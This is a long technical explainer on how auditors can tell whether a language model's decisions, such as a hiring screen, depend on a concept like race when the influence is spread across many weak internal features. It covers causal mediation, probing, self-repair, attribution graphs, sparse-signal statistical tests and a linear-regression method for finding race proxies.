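# Attributing model decisions when influence is spread across many weak features

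## What it means for a decision to depend on a concept

A model's decision depends on a concept if changing the concept would change the decision for at least some inputs. Examples of such concepts are an applicant's race, a user's stated opinion and an intent to deceive. Auditors and safety researchers look for this dependence with three families of methods: attribution, probing and causal mediation. None of these methods can read the concept directly from a neural network, because the network computes with long lists of numbers that aren't labelled with concepts such as "race".

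Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model that reads each résumé and answers yes or no to an interview. For a typical applicant whose name readers associate with white Americans, the probability of a yes is 65 per cent. Changing only the name to one that readers associate with Black Americans lowers the probability to 59 per cent. An engineer looks for the part of the model that causes the drop, but each part she tests changes the answer only slightly, if at all. The answer seems to depend on perceived race, even though no single feature explains the drop.

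A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and each one is loosely called a neuron. Layers also contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. From the final layer's vector for the last token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is the log odds of "yes" against "no". Log odds of 0 mean the two answers are equally likely, 0.60 means "yes" has a probability of 65 per cent, and 0.35 means it has a probability of 59 per cent. A "feature" is any measurable part of the input or of the model's internal state, from a phrase on the résumé to a neuron.

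### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write c = 0 for the first name and c = 1 for the second, and Y(c) for the log odds of a yes when an experimenter sets c and lets everything downstream respond. The total effect is

E[Y(c=1)] − E[Y(c=0)],

where E stands for the average over applicants. In the example it is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25. A social scientist can never watch the same employer judge the same application afresh under two names. With a network this is easy, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study that brought these ideas to language models. In their worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rises to 13.1. They express the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or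 about 92.6, where the hiring example uses a plain difference in log odds.

Part of a concept's total effect on a decision may pass through a mediator, a variable that the concept changes and that in turn changes the decision. Suppose a number M inside the hiring model represents how senior the applicant seems, and M is 0.8 under the first name and 0.5 under the second. The score is 0.2 − 0.1c + 0.5M. The experimenter can set c and M separately, so there are four possible runs. The last column is for a second model, in which M has a weight of only 0.3 when c = 1.

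| Name (c) | Seniority (M) | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines two effects of changing the name. The natural direct effect is the change in the model's output when the name changes but M keeps its old value. In the first model, this is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The natural indirect effect is the change in output when the name stays the same but M takes the value it would have had under the new name, which gives 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. In a linear model, the two add up to the total effect, here −0.25.

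In the second model, the direct and indirect effects do not sum to the total effect. The total effect is −0.35, but the direct effect is −0.26 and the indirect effect is still −0.15, which sum to −0.41. Pearl proves more generally that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from c = 1 back to c = 0. That reverse effect is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, and −0.26 − 0.09 = −0.35. When an auditor adds up the shares of a nonlinear network's parts, they therefore may not come to 100 per cent.

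Which effect matters depends on the complaint. Pearl quotes a 1996 American ruling under which the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This question concerns the direct effect of race, with qualifications held fixed. Swapping the name on a résumé suits this question because the listed degrees and jobs stay the same. Inside the model, though, the same swap measures a total effect, because every activation after the name may change.

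### Four claims that are easy to run together

An auditor who reports that race is "in" the hiring model could mean any of four things:

- Race is *encoded*: someone can read it from the activations. The evidence is a classifier that predicts race from the activations of applicants outside its training data.
- Race is *usable*: changing its internal representation can change the answer. This takes an intervention on the activations.
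- Race is *used*: the unmodified model's answer changes because of race on natural inputs. This takes a total effect, measured on realistic résumés with the model's insides left alone.
- The effect of race is *located*: the auditor has identified the parts that carry it. This takes a demonstration that those parts reproduce the total effect and that little of it remains without them.

A unit can encode a concept without affecting the network's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit encodes x perfectly, but changing it never affects the output because its outgoing weight is zero.

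Without the third unit, the network outputs 0 for every input, so it does not use x. Patching, which replaces all or part of an internal state with its value from another run, can still make the network appear to use x. Input 1 produces the hidden state (1, 0) and input 5 produces (5, 0). If we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that weights both units equally, the state becomes (3, 2) and the output jumps from 0 to 4. The output changes because the patch carries variation from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to the second, which can affect the output but stays at 0 in unmodified runs. Along this direction, x is encoded and usable, but the unmodified network does not use it.

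Copying the whole state, (5, 0), leaves the output at 0, which is the correct result for this network. The difference comes from the direction at right angles to the patched one, which moves the output by −4 when patched alone. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that in any network, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

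Real models show the same thing. Makelov and colleagues tested one layer of GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to pick the right one of two names. Patching the full layer moved the model's preference 8 per cent the wrong way, while patching one learned direction within the layer moved it 46.7 per cent the intended way. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that, on the CausalGym benchmark, the best-known method for learning such directions has a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state. They attribute most of this kind of excess to training objectives that reward a larger effect. Researchers still dispute whether the GPT-2 case involves a dormant pathway, and Makelov and colleagues note that the roles of the directions in their three-unit network depend on the choice of axes. Either way, a large effect from a learned patch is evidence that a concept is usable, but to show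 that the model uses it, an auditor needs to compare that effect with the effect of patching the whole state or, better, of changing the input.

A model can also use a concept without anyone being able to locate it inside the model. In the hiring example, swapping the name shows that the model's answer depends on the name, but the engineer still cannot point to where in the model this happens.

### What the methods measure

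Attribution assigns each feature a share of an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) shows that the same few techniques can assign shares to input features, training examples or internal components. These techniques are removing something and observing the output, computing a gradient, and fitting a simple linear model that approximates the original locally. Removing one feature at a time misses interactions. If either of two phrases on a résumé is enough to lower the applicant's score by a point, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both phrases get a share of zero. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features, assigns each phrase half of the lost point. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so with many features the Shapley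 value has to be approximated. All these methods assign shares to features, so a claim about race needs a further premise about which features stand for race. A share is also only one number, which may not capture a feature's causal role. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) constructs a network in which a standard attribution method fails to distinguish two internal representations with different causal roles.

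Probing trains a simple classifier, the probe, to read a concept from activations, and its accuracy measures how well the concept is encoded. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions against inferring more from that accuracy, because the probe may pick up something merely correlated with the concept, a flexible enough probe can fit noise, and later layers may not use the information the probe found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) stresses that models also encode properties incidentally, so high accuracy does not show that the task needs the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) adds a causal test by erasing the information that linear probes can read and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This is closer to measuring whether the model uses the concept, though erasure may create a state that the model never produces by itself.

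Causal mediation measures how much of a total effect flows through a chosen part of the model. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces the value of a neuron or attention head with its value on a second input, and records the change in the output. Vig and colleagues did this for gender bias in GPT-2 Small and found that the dependence was concentrated in a few features, since intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. Of the three families of methods, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that a dependence is "located" in particular parts, but only for the parts and combinations that the experimenter tested.

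### A cue is not the concept

The auditor's name swap does not isolate race, because names signal more than race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 respondents in the United States. On average, respondents assumed that people with names typical of Black and Hispanic Americans had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Stating the person's degree did not eliminate the difference in perceived class between Black and white names, although an Ivy League degree made it much smaller.

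Language models respond to the same bundle. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) varies only the name on hiring, lending and triage profiles, and also asks models what the names suggest. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the socioeconomic status they inferred varied with it. The name therefore has at least two mediators, perceived race and perceived class, and swapping the name measures their joint effect. If all of the −0.25 ran through perceived class, the decision would depend on the name without depending on race in the narrow sense. Experiments on the model can't settle whether a class stereotype triggered by a Black-associated name should count as an effect of race, because that depends on how one defines race.

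An auditor can signal the concept in several ways and check whether the results agree. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests to three models for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or plain statement. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. Shifts in the models' answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same cue, but at only about 0.66 between different cues for the same group.

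OLMo2-7B never classified a writer of African American Vernacular English as Black when asked, but dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models, so the cue affected its answers without any sign that it had inferred race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, by contrast, the race that the model inferred was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with only $238 for the race that the cue was meant to signal. These figures are regression coefficients, not the results of interventions, but they suggest that something like perceived race mediates part of the effect in that case.

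### Why an effect can look spread out

Suppose the engineer at the hiring company tests a hundred features one by one and each moves the score by at most 0.0025. Several quite different models would produce this result.

In the simplest case, the dependence is diffuse, with a hundred separate features, each meaningful on its own, contributing 0.0025 each for a total of 0.25. To test whether the contributions add up this way, one can change all the features together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Effects can also add up when they are concentrated in a few components. When Vig and colleagues made this comparison for attention heads, the sum differed from the joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, although a few heads produced most of the effect.

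Suppose instead that two features are redundant, each sufficient to lower the score by the full 0.25. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so their individual effects sum to zero, but removing both restores the score. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. In a variant, the backup is inactive until the first component fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this behavior, which has been observed in language models, as self-repair. A component can then have a large direct effect on the output but a small total effect, because later layers compensate for its removal. A null result from a single intervention is therefore weak evidence of no causal role, a point that *Representation in large language models* (2025)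 also makes. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, both by removing them and by activating them where they are normally inactive. He adds that contributions in neural networks are more often additive than truly redundant, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown the two-rocks case in a large language model.

A concentrated effect may also look diffuse because the engineer is using the wrong features. Models often represent a concept as a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. If a model represents race as a direction with equal weight on a hundred neurons, and the score depends on the activation along that direction, each neuron carries one hundredth of the effect. An engineer who examines the neurons one at a time can't distinguish this from a diffuse effect, even though the activation along the direction carries the whole effect. Researchers try to avoid this mistake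 with better lists of features, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn from activations.

To call the dependence concentrated, the engineer needs a direction whose coordinate tracks race and little else, and which moves the scores of new applicants about as far as copying the whole state does, and no further. Finding one direction that carries the full effect is not enough. Just before the output, the score is close to a weighted sum of the activations, so the direction of the weights always carries the full effect, but it carries the effects of seniority and spelling mistakes along with that of race.

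## A constructed model with four hundred weak features

An auditor can show that many weak features together produce an effect without being able to identify any one of them. An invented case makes this easy to see because the right answer is fixed in advance.

Suppose the engineer at the hiring company has a list of 10,000 features inside the model. Over a sample of résumé pairs that differ only in the name, she measures how far the name moves the answer through each feature, then divides each feature's average by its standard error. The resulting score for each feature is normally distributed around its true mean with a variance of 1, and all the scores are independent. Four hundred features carry part of the effect, and their scores have a mean of 1. The other 9,600 are empty, meaning they carry none of the effect, and their scores have a mean of 0. A single score is weak evidence of whether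 a feature is empty, since about a third of the empty features will score above 1 or below -1 by chance.

### The largest score and the sum of squares

The engineer could use the max test, which considers only the largest score. Some of 10,000 scores will be large by chance, so she applies a Bonferroni correction. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, she allows each feature a chance of 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million. An empty feature's score has that chance of exceeding 4.565 in absolute value, so she uses 4.565 as her cut-off.

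A score with a mean of 1 exceeds the cut-off about 182 times in a million. The expected number of scores above the cut-off is therefore 0.073 from the 400 weak features and another 0.048 from the empty features. The chance that at least one score exceeds the cut-off is 1 − e^(−0.121), or about 11 per cent, which is little better than the false-alarm rate. When a score does exceed the cut-off, it comes from an empty feature about four times in ten.

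Alternatively, she could square all the scores and add them up, which is the simplest form of analysis of variance (ANOVA). If every feature is empty, the sum has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141, and it exceeds 10,234 only 5 per cent of the time. Each weak feature adds the square of its mean, 1, to the expected sum, so the 400 together raise it to 10,400. The standard deviation grows to about 147. The cut-off of 10,234 is 1.13 standard deviations below the new expected sum, so the test detects the effect about 87 per cent of the time.

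If one feature instead carries the whole effect, with a mean of 6, and the other 9,999 are empty, the strong feature exceeds the threshold of 4.565 with a probability of 92.4 per cent. The max test's power is slightly higher, at 92.8 per cent, because an empty feature occasionally exceeds the threshold too. The sum of squares rises by only 36 on average, against a standard deviation of 141, and detects the effect about 8 per cent of the time.

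| Features with an effect | Max test | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 400 with a mean of 1 | 11% | 87% |
| 1 with a mean of 6 | 93% | 8% |

### Which test suits which case

*Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows how the best test depends on the number of features with an effect. That number is written as p^(1−α), where p is the total number of features and α runs from 0, when every feature has an effect, to 1, when only one does. With 10,000 features in total, α = 1/2 corresponds to 100 features with an effect and α = 3/4 to ten. The 400 weak features give an α of about 0.35.

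For α up to 1/2, the sum of squares is near-optimal. In this range, detection depends on the ratio A²S/√p, where S is the number of features with an effect and A is the mean of their scores. As p grows, every test becomes powerless if this ratio shrinks to zero, and the sum of squares becomes fully reliable if the ratio grows without limit. The ratio is 4 for the 400 weak features and 0.36 for the single strong one. For α of 3/4 or more, the max test is optimal. Between 1/2 and 3/4, neither test is optimal, and the recommended test is a third one called higher criticism.

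Higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey, asks whether there are too many moderately large scores. For each threshold t, it compares N(t), the number of scores larger than t in size, with the number that noise would produce:

HC = the maximum over t of [N(t) − p·q(t)] / √(p·q(t)·(1 − q(t))),

where q(t) is the chance that an empty feature scores above t in size. At t = 2, noise alone would produce 455 such scores, and the model with 400 weak features produces 501 on average. The excess of 46 is about 2.2 standard deviations. Because the statistic takes the largest excess over all thresholds, its cut-off has to allow for that search.

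Suppose 40 of the 10,000 features have an effect, so α is about 0.6. Under the formulas of Arias-Castro and colleagues, the weakest detectable mean is 1.36 for higher criticism and 1.58 for the max test. Between those values, the largest score usually belongs to a feature with no effect, but the effect is still detectable from the scores as a whole. These thresholds assume infinitely many features and are too low for 10,000. With 40 features of mean 2, the max test detects the effect only 23 per cent of the time and the sum of squares 30 per cent. In simulations by Arias-Castro and colleagues with 10,000 features, the sum of squares clearly beat the max test once 100 features had an effect, and higher criticism stayed competitive at every level of sparsity.

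### Detecting an effect without locating it

The sum of squares shows that some features have an effect, but it doesn't identify which ones. If the engineer listed the roughly 501 features with scores above 2 in absolute value, only about 64 of them would have any effect.

Collecting more data makes the effect detectable well before it shows which features carry it. Four times as many résumé pairs would double the means of the 400 scores to 2. The max test would then detect the effect 88 per cent of the time, but on average only two of the 400 features would exceed the threshold. To give each feature an even chance of exceeding it, she would need about 21 times the original number of pairs. Even then, each feature would carry only a small share of the effect, because more data reduces the noise without changing the shares.

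A sum of squares can also be significant when the decision doesn't change. Suppose 200 of the features raise the applicant's score and 200 lower it by the same amount. This doesn't affect the squares, so the test still succeeds 87 per cent of the time. But the contributions cancel, and swapping the name doesn't change the average answer, so the engineer still needs to measure the total effect. If she has reason to think that all 400 features push the same way, she can also add up the raw scores. Their sum has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, and a one-sided test on it detects the effect 99 per cent of the time.

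### Correlated features and sampled prompts

Real features are correlated, and this can make the sum-of-squares test unreliable. In an extreme case, the 10,000 scores form 100 groups of 100 identical copies, all of them empty. The sum still has a mean of 10,000, but its standard deviation is ten times as large, and it exceeds the cut-off of 10,234 about 42 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The results of Arias-Castro and colleagues hold when most pairs of features are only weakly correlated, and for a few special patterns of stronger correlation. The features of a language model may not meet either condition.

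The engineer can avoid the assumption by estimating the null distribution from her own data. For each résumé pair, she flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the two name labels for all 10,000 features at once. She then recomputes every score and the sum of squares. Repeating this a thousand times gives her a thousand sums from data in which the labels are random but the correlations between features are intact. If the real sum is larger than 950 of them, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. The same procedure gives a cut-off for the largest score or for higher criticism.

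The noise in the scores comes from the choice of prompts, because a model's computation on a fixed prompt is deterministic. Running the same résumé twice gives the same log odds, so any change from removing a feature is a real effect on that résumé. But a single pair of prompts can mislead. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where the task is to choose between "John" and "Mary". The model has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", a third of the 3-logit difference he was trying to explain. Averaging over pairs with the two names swapped cancels the bias.

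Attribution patching scores each activation by multiplying its change between two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every activation, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. For a larger GPT-2 model and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster at scoring every attention head at every token. However, it is a linear approximation that varies each activation while holding the others fixed, so it can't measure interactions between them.

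### Redundancy and self-repair

All three tests can fail when features interact. Suppose all 400 features are redundant, like the two in the earlier example, so that any one of them is enough to lower the applicant's score by 0.25, and the second name activates them all. If the engineer scores features by removing them one at a time, the remaining redundant features still lower the applicant's score by the full 0.25. All 10,000 feature scores therefore have a mean of 0, and the sum of squares gives a positive result only 5 per cent of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

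To find the dependence, the engineer has to remove features in groups. There are about 50 million pairs, and removing a pair would not be enough here. Removing a random half of the features would take out every member of a redundant group of three one time in eight, but every member of a group of ten only one time in 1,024. In this model, it is easier to silence all 400 features and then restore them one at a time, because each restores the whole effect by itself.

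Language models show a milder version of this behaviour. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, but the model's preference for the right name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

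Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every measurement that tests one component at a time on the intact model. To find backups, they instead measure how much a head's effect grows once the name movers are removed. Ranking heads by this growth placed a backup above a non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But the ranking depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. When a decision depends on many weak features, an auditor may not have a suitable set of components to remove first.

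Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much repair follows the removal of a single head. They compared the head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds directly to the correct token's logit, with the actual change in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary training text, they found partial repair for many heads. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, in which case removing a useful head improved the prediction.

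Part of this repair comes from rescaling, which researchers often ignore. Before computing logits, the model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the repair to this effect. Another part comes from components that normally push against the prediction. In GPT-2 Small, two heads lower the logits of names that other heads have promoted. After the name movers are gone, these two have less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair to them. *The Hydra Effect* reports something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, and later blocks of neurons that usually push the top answer down did so less. This model had not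 been trained with random parts switched off, as developers sometimes do to make a network robust.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in the cases they studied, "self-repair" does not involve a backup component switching on when another one fails. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They weakened the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how much other components contributed. Most contributions changed in a straight line from the first step, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise.

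Of 81 components downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a reliable slope. Fifty-two of them were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which oppose the core in the unmodified model and oppose it less as the core's signal fades. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between with a median error of about 9 per cent of the response range. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

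Tests on single features can detect a counterweight, which already has an effect in the intact model (though with the opposite sign), but not a dormant backup, which has no effect there. The evidence for counterweights is good but narrow, since it comes mostly from a one-word verdict on simple facts, and the researchers chose components whose outputs relate to truth or falsity. Under either explanation, removing one component at a time understates how much the model relies on each one.

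### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph maps how features combine to produce one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. In their method, a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is trained to reproduce the outputs of the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. It does this using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to all later ones.

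For a given prompt, the researchers replace the blocks of neurons with these features. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and all direct connections between its features are linear. The graph has a node for every active feature, input token, correction and candidate output. The edge from feature s to feature t equals a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

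The corrections are the error nodes. They contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". In the largest dictionary for Haiku, with 30 million features, the average reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops there unexplained. For one prompt, in which a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal. Training penalises active features, which works against using features to represent many tiny contributions, so some of a diffuse effect may end up in the error nodes.

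Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

If a feature provides half the input to a second feature, and the second provides a tenth of the input to the output, the first has an influence of 0.05 along that path. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they account for 80 per cent of the total. Among the nodes they kept, they then keep the edges that account for 98 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

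The table gives the results for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens in the graph, and both error nodes and pruned nodes lower it.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

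Pruning by rank is most likely to remove effects that are spread across many weak features. Suppose that 60 strong features together carry 80 per cent of the influence, and 400 weak ones carry 0.05 per cent each. The default setting keeps the 60 and discards the 400, which together carry a fifth of the influence. Most of what a hiring model computes about a résumé has nothing to do with the name, so the discarded fifth could contain the whole effect of race. An auditor who finds no race feature in the pruned graph has therefore learned little about whether race affects the model's decisions.

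The dictionary can also split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes" and test each group as a unit. This recovers some effects that testing single features would miss, but only if the researcher recognises which features belong together. They often had to push a group well below zero, rather than just switch it off, to change the output noticeably, and they suspect that the groups capture only part of each mechanism. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

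### What many small weights do together

In the constructed model, 400 weak features add up to a detectable effect. Whether the many weak connections in a trained model add up in the same way has to be tested. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this in a single-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which they call virtual weights. Each connected pair has its own weight, for a total of about 331 million. In the original model, all these connections share activations that are only 256 numbers long, so the model can't adjust each connection independently, and some exist only as side effects of others. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

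For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN", which occurs near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other paths through the model usually outweigh it. An auditor who treated the model's largest weights as a guide to its behaviour would be misled here.

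The researchers ranked the virtual weights by how much each one changes the model's output, then removed them, starting with the weakest. Removing the weakest 70 per cent, about 232 million weights, raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 0.01 nats per token. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 nats. For comparison, all the weights together reduce the loss by about 4.94 nats relative to random guessing. The great majority of weak connections in this model therefore have almost no effect on the loss, even combined.

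That result is about average performance on ordinary text. An average increase of 0.01 nats per token could come from an increase of one nat on one token in a hundred. If a model used race only on rare prompts, pruning the weights responsible could barely change the average. To rule this out, an auditor would have to repeat the pruning and measure the change on the decisions in question.

Turner and colleagues also removed the weights in a random sample of 7,765, one at a time, and recorded the change in loss to estimate whether each weight helped or harmed the model. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones, and 2.43 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the benefit. That is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of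 single removals, so redundancy could distort it. The researchers suspect that the features they used to describe the model are part of the problem, since the same model can look dense when described with one set of features and sparse with another.

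## Race proxies in a crime-prediction model

A linear regression avoids many of these difficulties because its features are its inputs, each input has a known weight, and the inputs don't interact, but its dependence on race can still be spread across many inputs. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a method for finding such a dependence and tests it on two crime-prediction datasets. Neither of the paper's models has race as an input, so they can depend on race only through proxies. A proxy is a variable, or a weighted combination of variables, that stands in for a protected attribute.

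### Association and influence

A linear model's prediction is a sum of terms, Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. Yeom and colleagues define a component of the model as any sum that keeps a fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

An α of 0 leaves a term out, and an α of 1 keeps it whole. Fractions matter because all of one term plus half of another may correlate with race more strongly than either term alone or both in full.

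The association of a component P with the protected attribute Z is their squared correlation, Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z)). The component's influence is its variance as a share of the variance of the predictions, Var(P) / Var(Ŷ). Variance measures influence because, if one randomly chosen person's value of P is replaced with another's and the rest of the sum stays the same, the average squared change in the prediction is twice the variance of P.

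A model has "proxy use" if at least one component reaches chosen thresholds for both association with race and influence on the predictions. An input that tracks race closely doesn't qualify if its weight is near zero, and neither does one that drives the predictions but is unrelated to race. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.22.

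In the terms used earlier, association shows that a component encodes race, and influence shows that this encoding is usable. Influence doesn't show that the model uses race on natural inputs, because swapping P between two people can create combinations of inputs that no real person has.

### How weak proxies add up

Suppose k inputs each have a correlation of r with race and are otherwise independent: Xᵢ = rZ + √(1 − r²)eᵢ, where Z and the noise terms eᵢ all have a variance of 1. When a model adds the inputs up, the part due to race grows in step and has a variance of k²r². The noise partly cancels, so its variance is only k(1 − r²). The association of the sum is therefore

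k²r² / (k²r² + k(1 − r²)) = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²).

If each input has a correlation of r = 0.2 with race, its association with race is 0.04. Twenty-four inputs together have an association of 0.5, and 50 have about 0.68. If the model simply adds up the 50 inputs, each has an influence of 1/148, or 0.7 per cent. With the thresholds for association and influence both set at 0.05, no single input counts as a proxy, but the model as a whole does. Similarly, the sum of squares detected 400 weak features that the max test missed.

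This result depends on the noise being independent. With a correlation of just 0.1 between noise terms, the association of 50 inputs falls to 0.26, and adding more inputs cannot raise it above 0.29.

### Searching for the worst proxy

There are infinitely many components, so Yeom and colleagues use optimisation to find the weights α that maximise influence, subject to a minimum association. They represent each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so components with an association of at least 0.85 lie within about 23 degrees of the arrow for race or of its opposite. They look for the longest arrow in that cone. If even that arrow is too short to reach the influence threshold, the model contains no proxy.

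A solver maximising a length may stop at an arrow that is longer than its neighbours but not the longest overall. The approximate version instead maximises the sum of the individual terms' lengths, each multiplied by its α. This is a linear function, which standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. The sum of the terms' lengths is never less than the length of their sum, so the result is an upper bound on influence.

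If the bound is below the threshold, the auditor can clear the model. A bound above the threshold is inconclusive, because the arrows may point in different directions and add up to a much shorter total. The auditor can then compute the true influence of the component that the solver returned. If that influence exceeds the threshold, the model fails the audit. If it doesn't, the result is still inconclusive, because a different component could exceed the threshold.

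Yeom and colleagues ran both versions on data from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a model with eight inputs that the city's police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they trained a linear regression to imitate its scores for 290,085 people. The regression explained about 80 per cent of the variance in those scores, and the rest could depend on race in ways this analysis can't detect.

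| Minimum association with race | Influence found by exact search | Upper bound | True influence of the approximate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.008 |

With both thresholds at 0.05, the bound of 0.027 is low enough to clear the imitation model. With a minimum association of 0.02 and an influence threshold of 0.5, the bound of 0.67 would raise a false alarm. With an influence threshold of 0.2, the exact search finds a component that qualifies, but the approximate solution falls just short. However, the exact search stopped early in the last two rows, and in the last row the approximate search found a slightly more influential component.

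### Fifty-eight inputs that stand in for race

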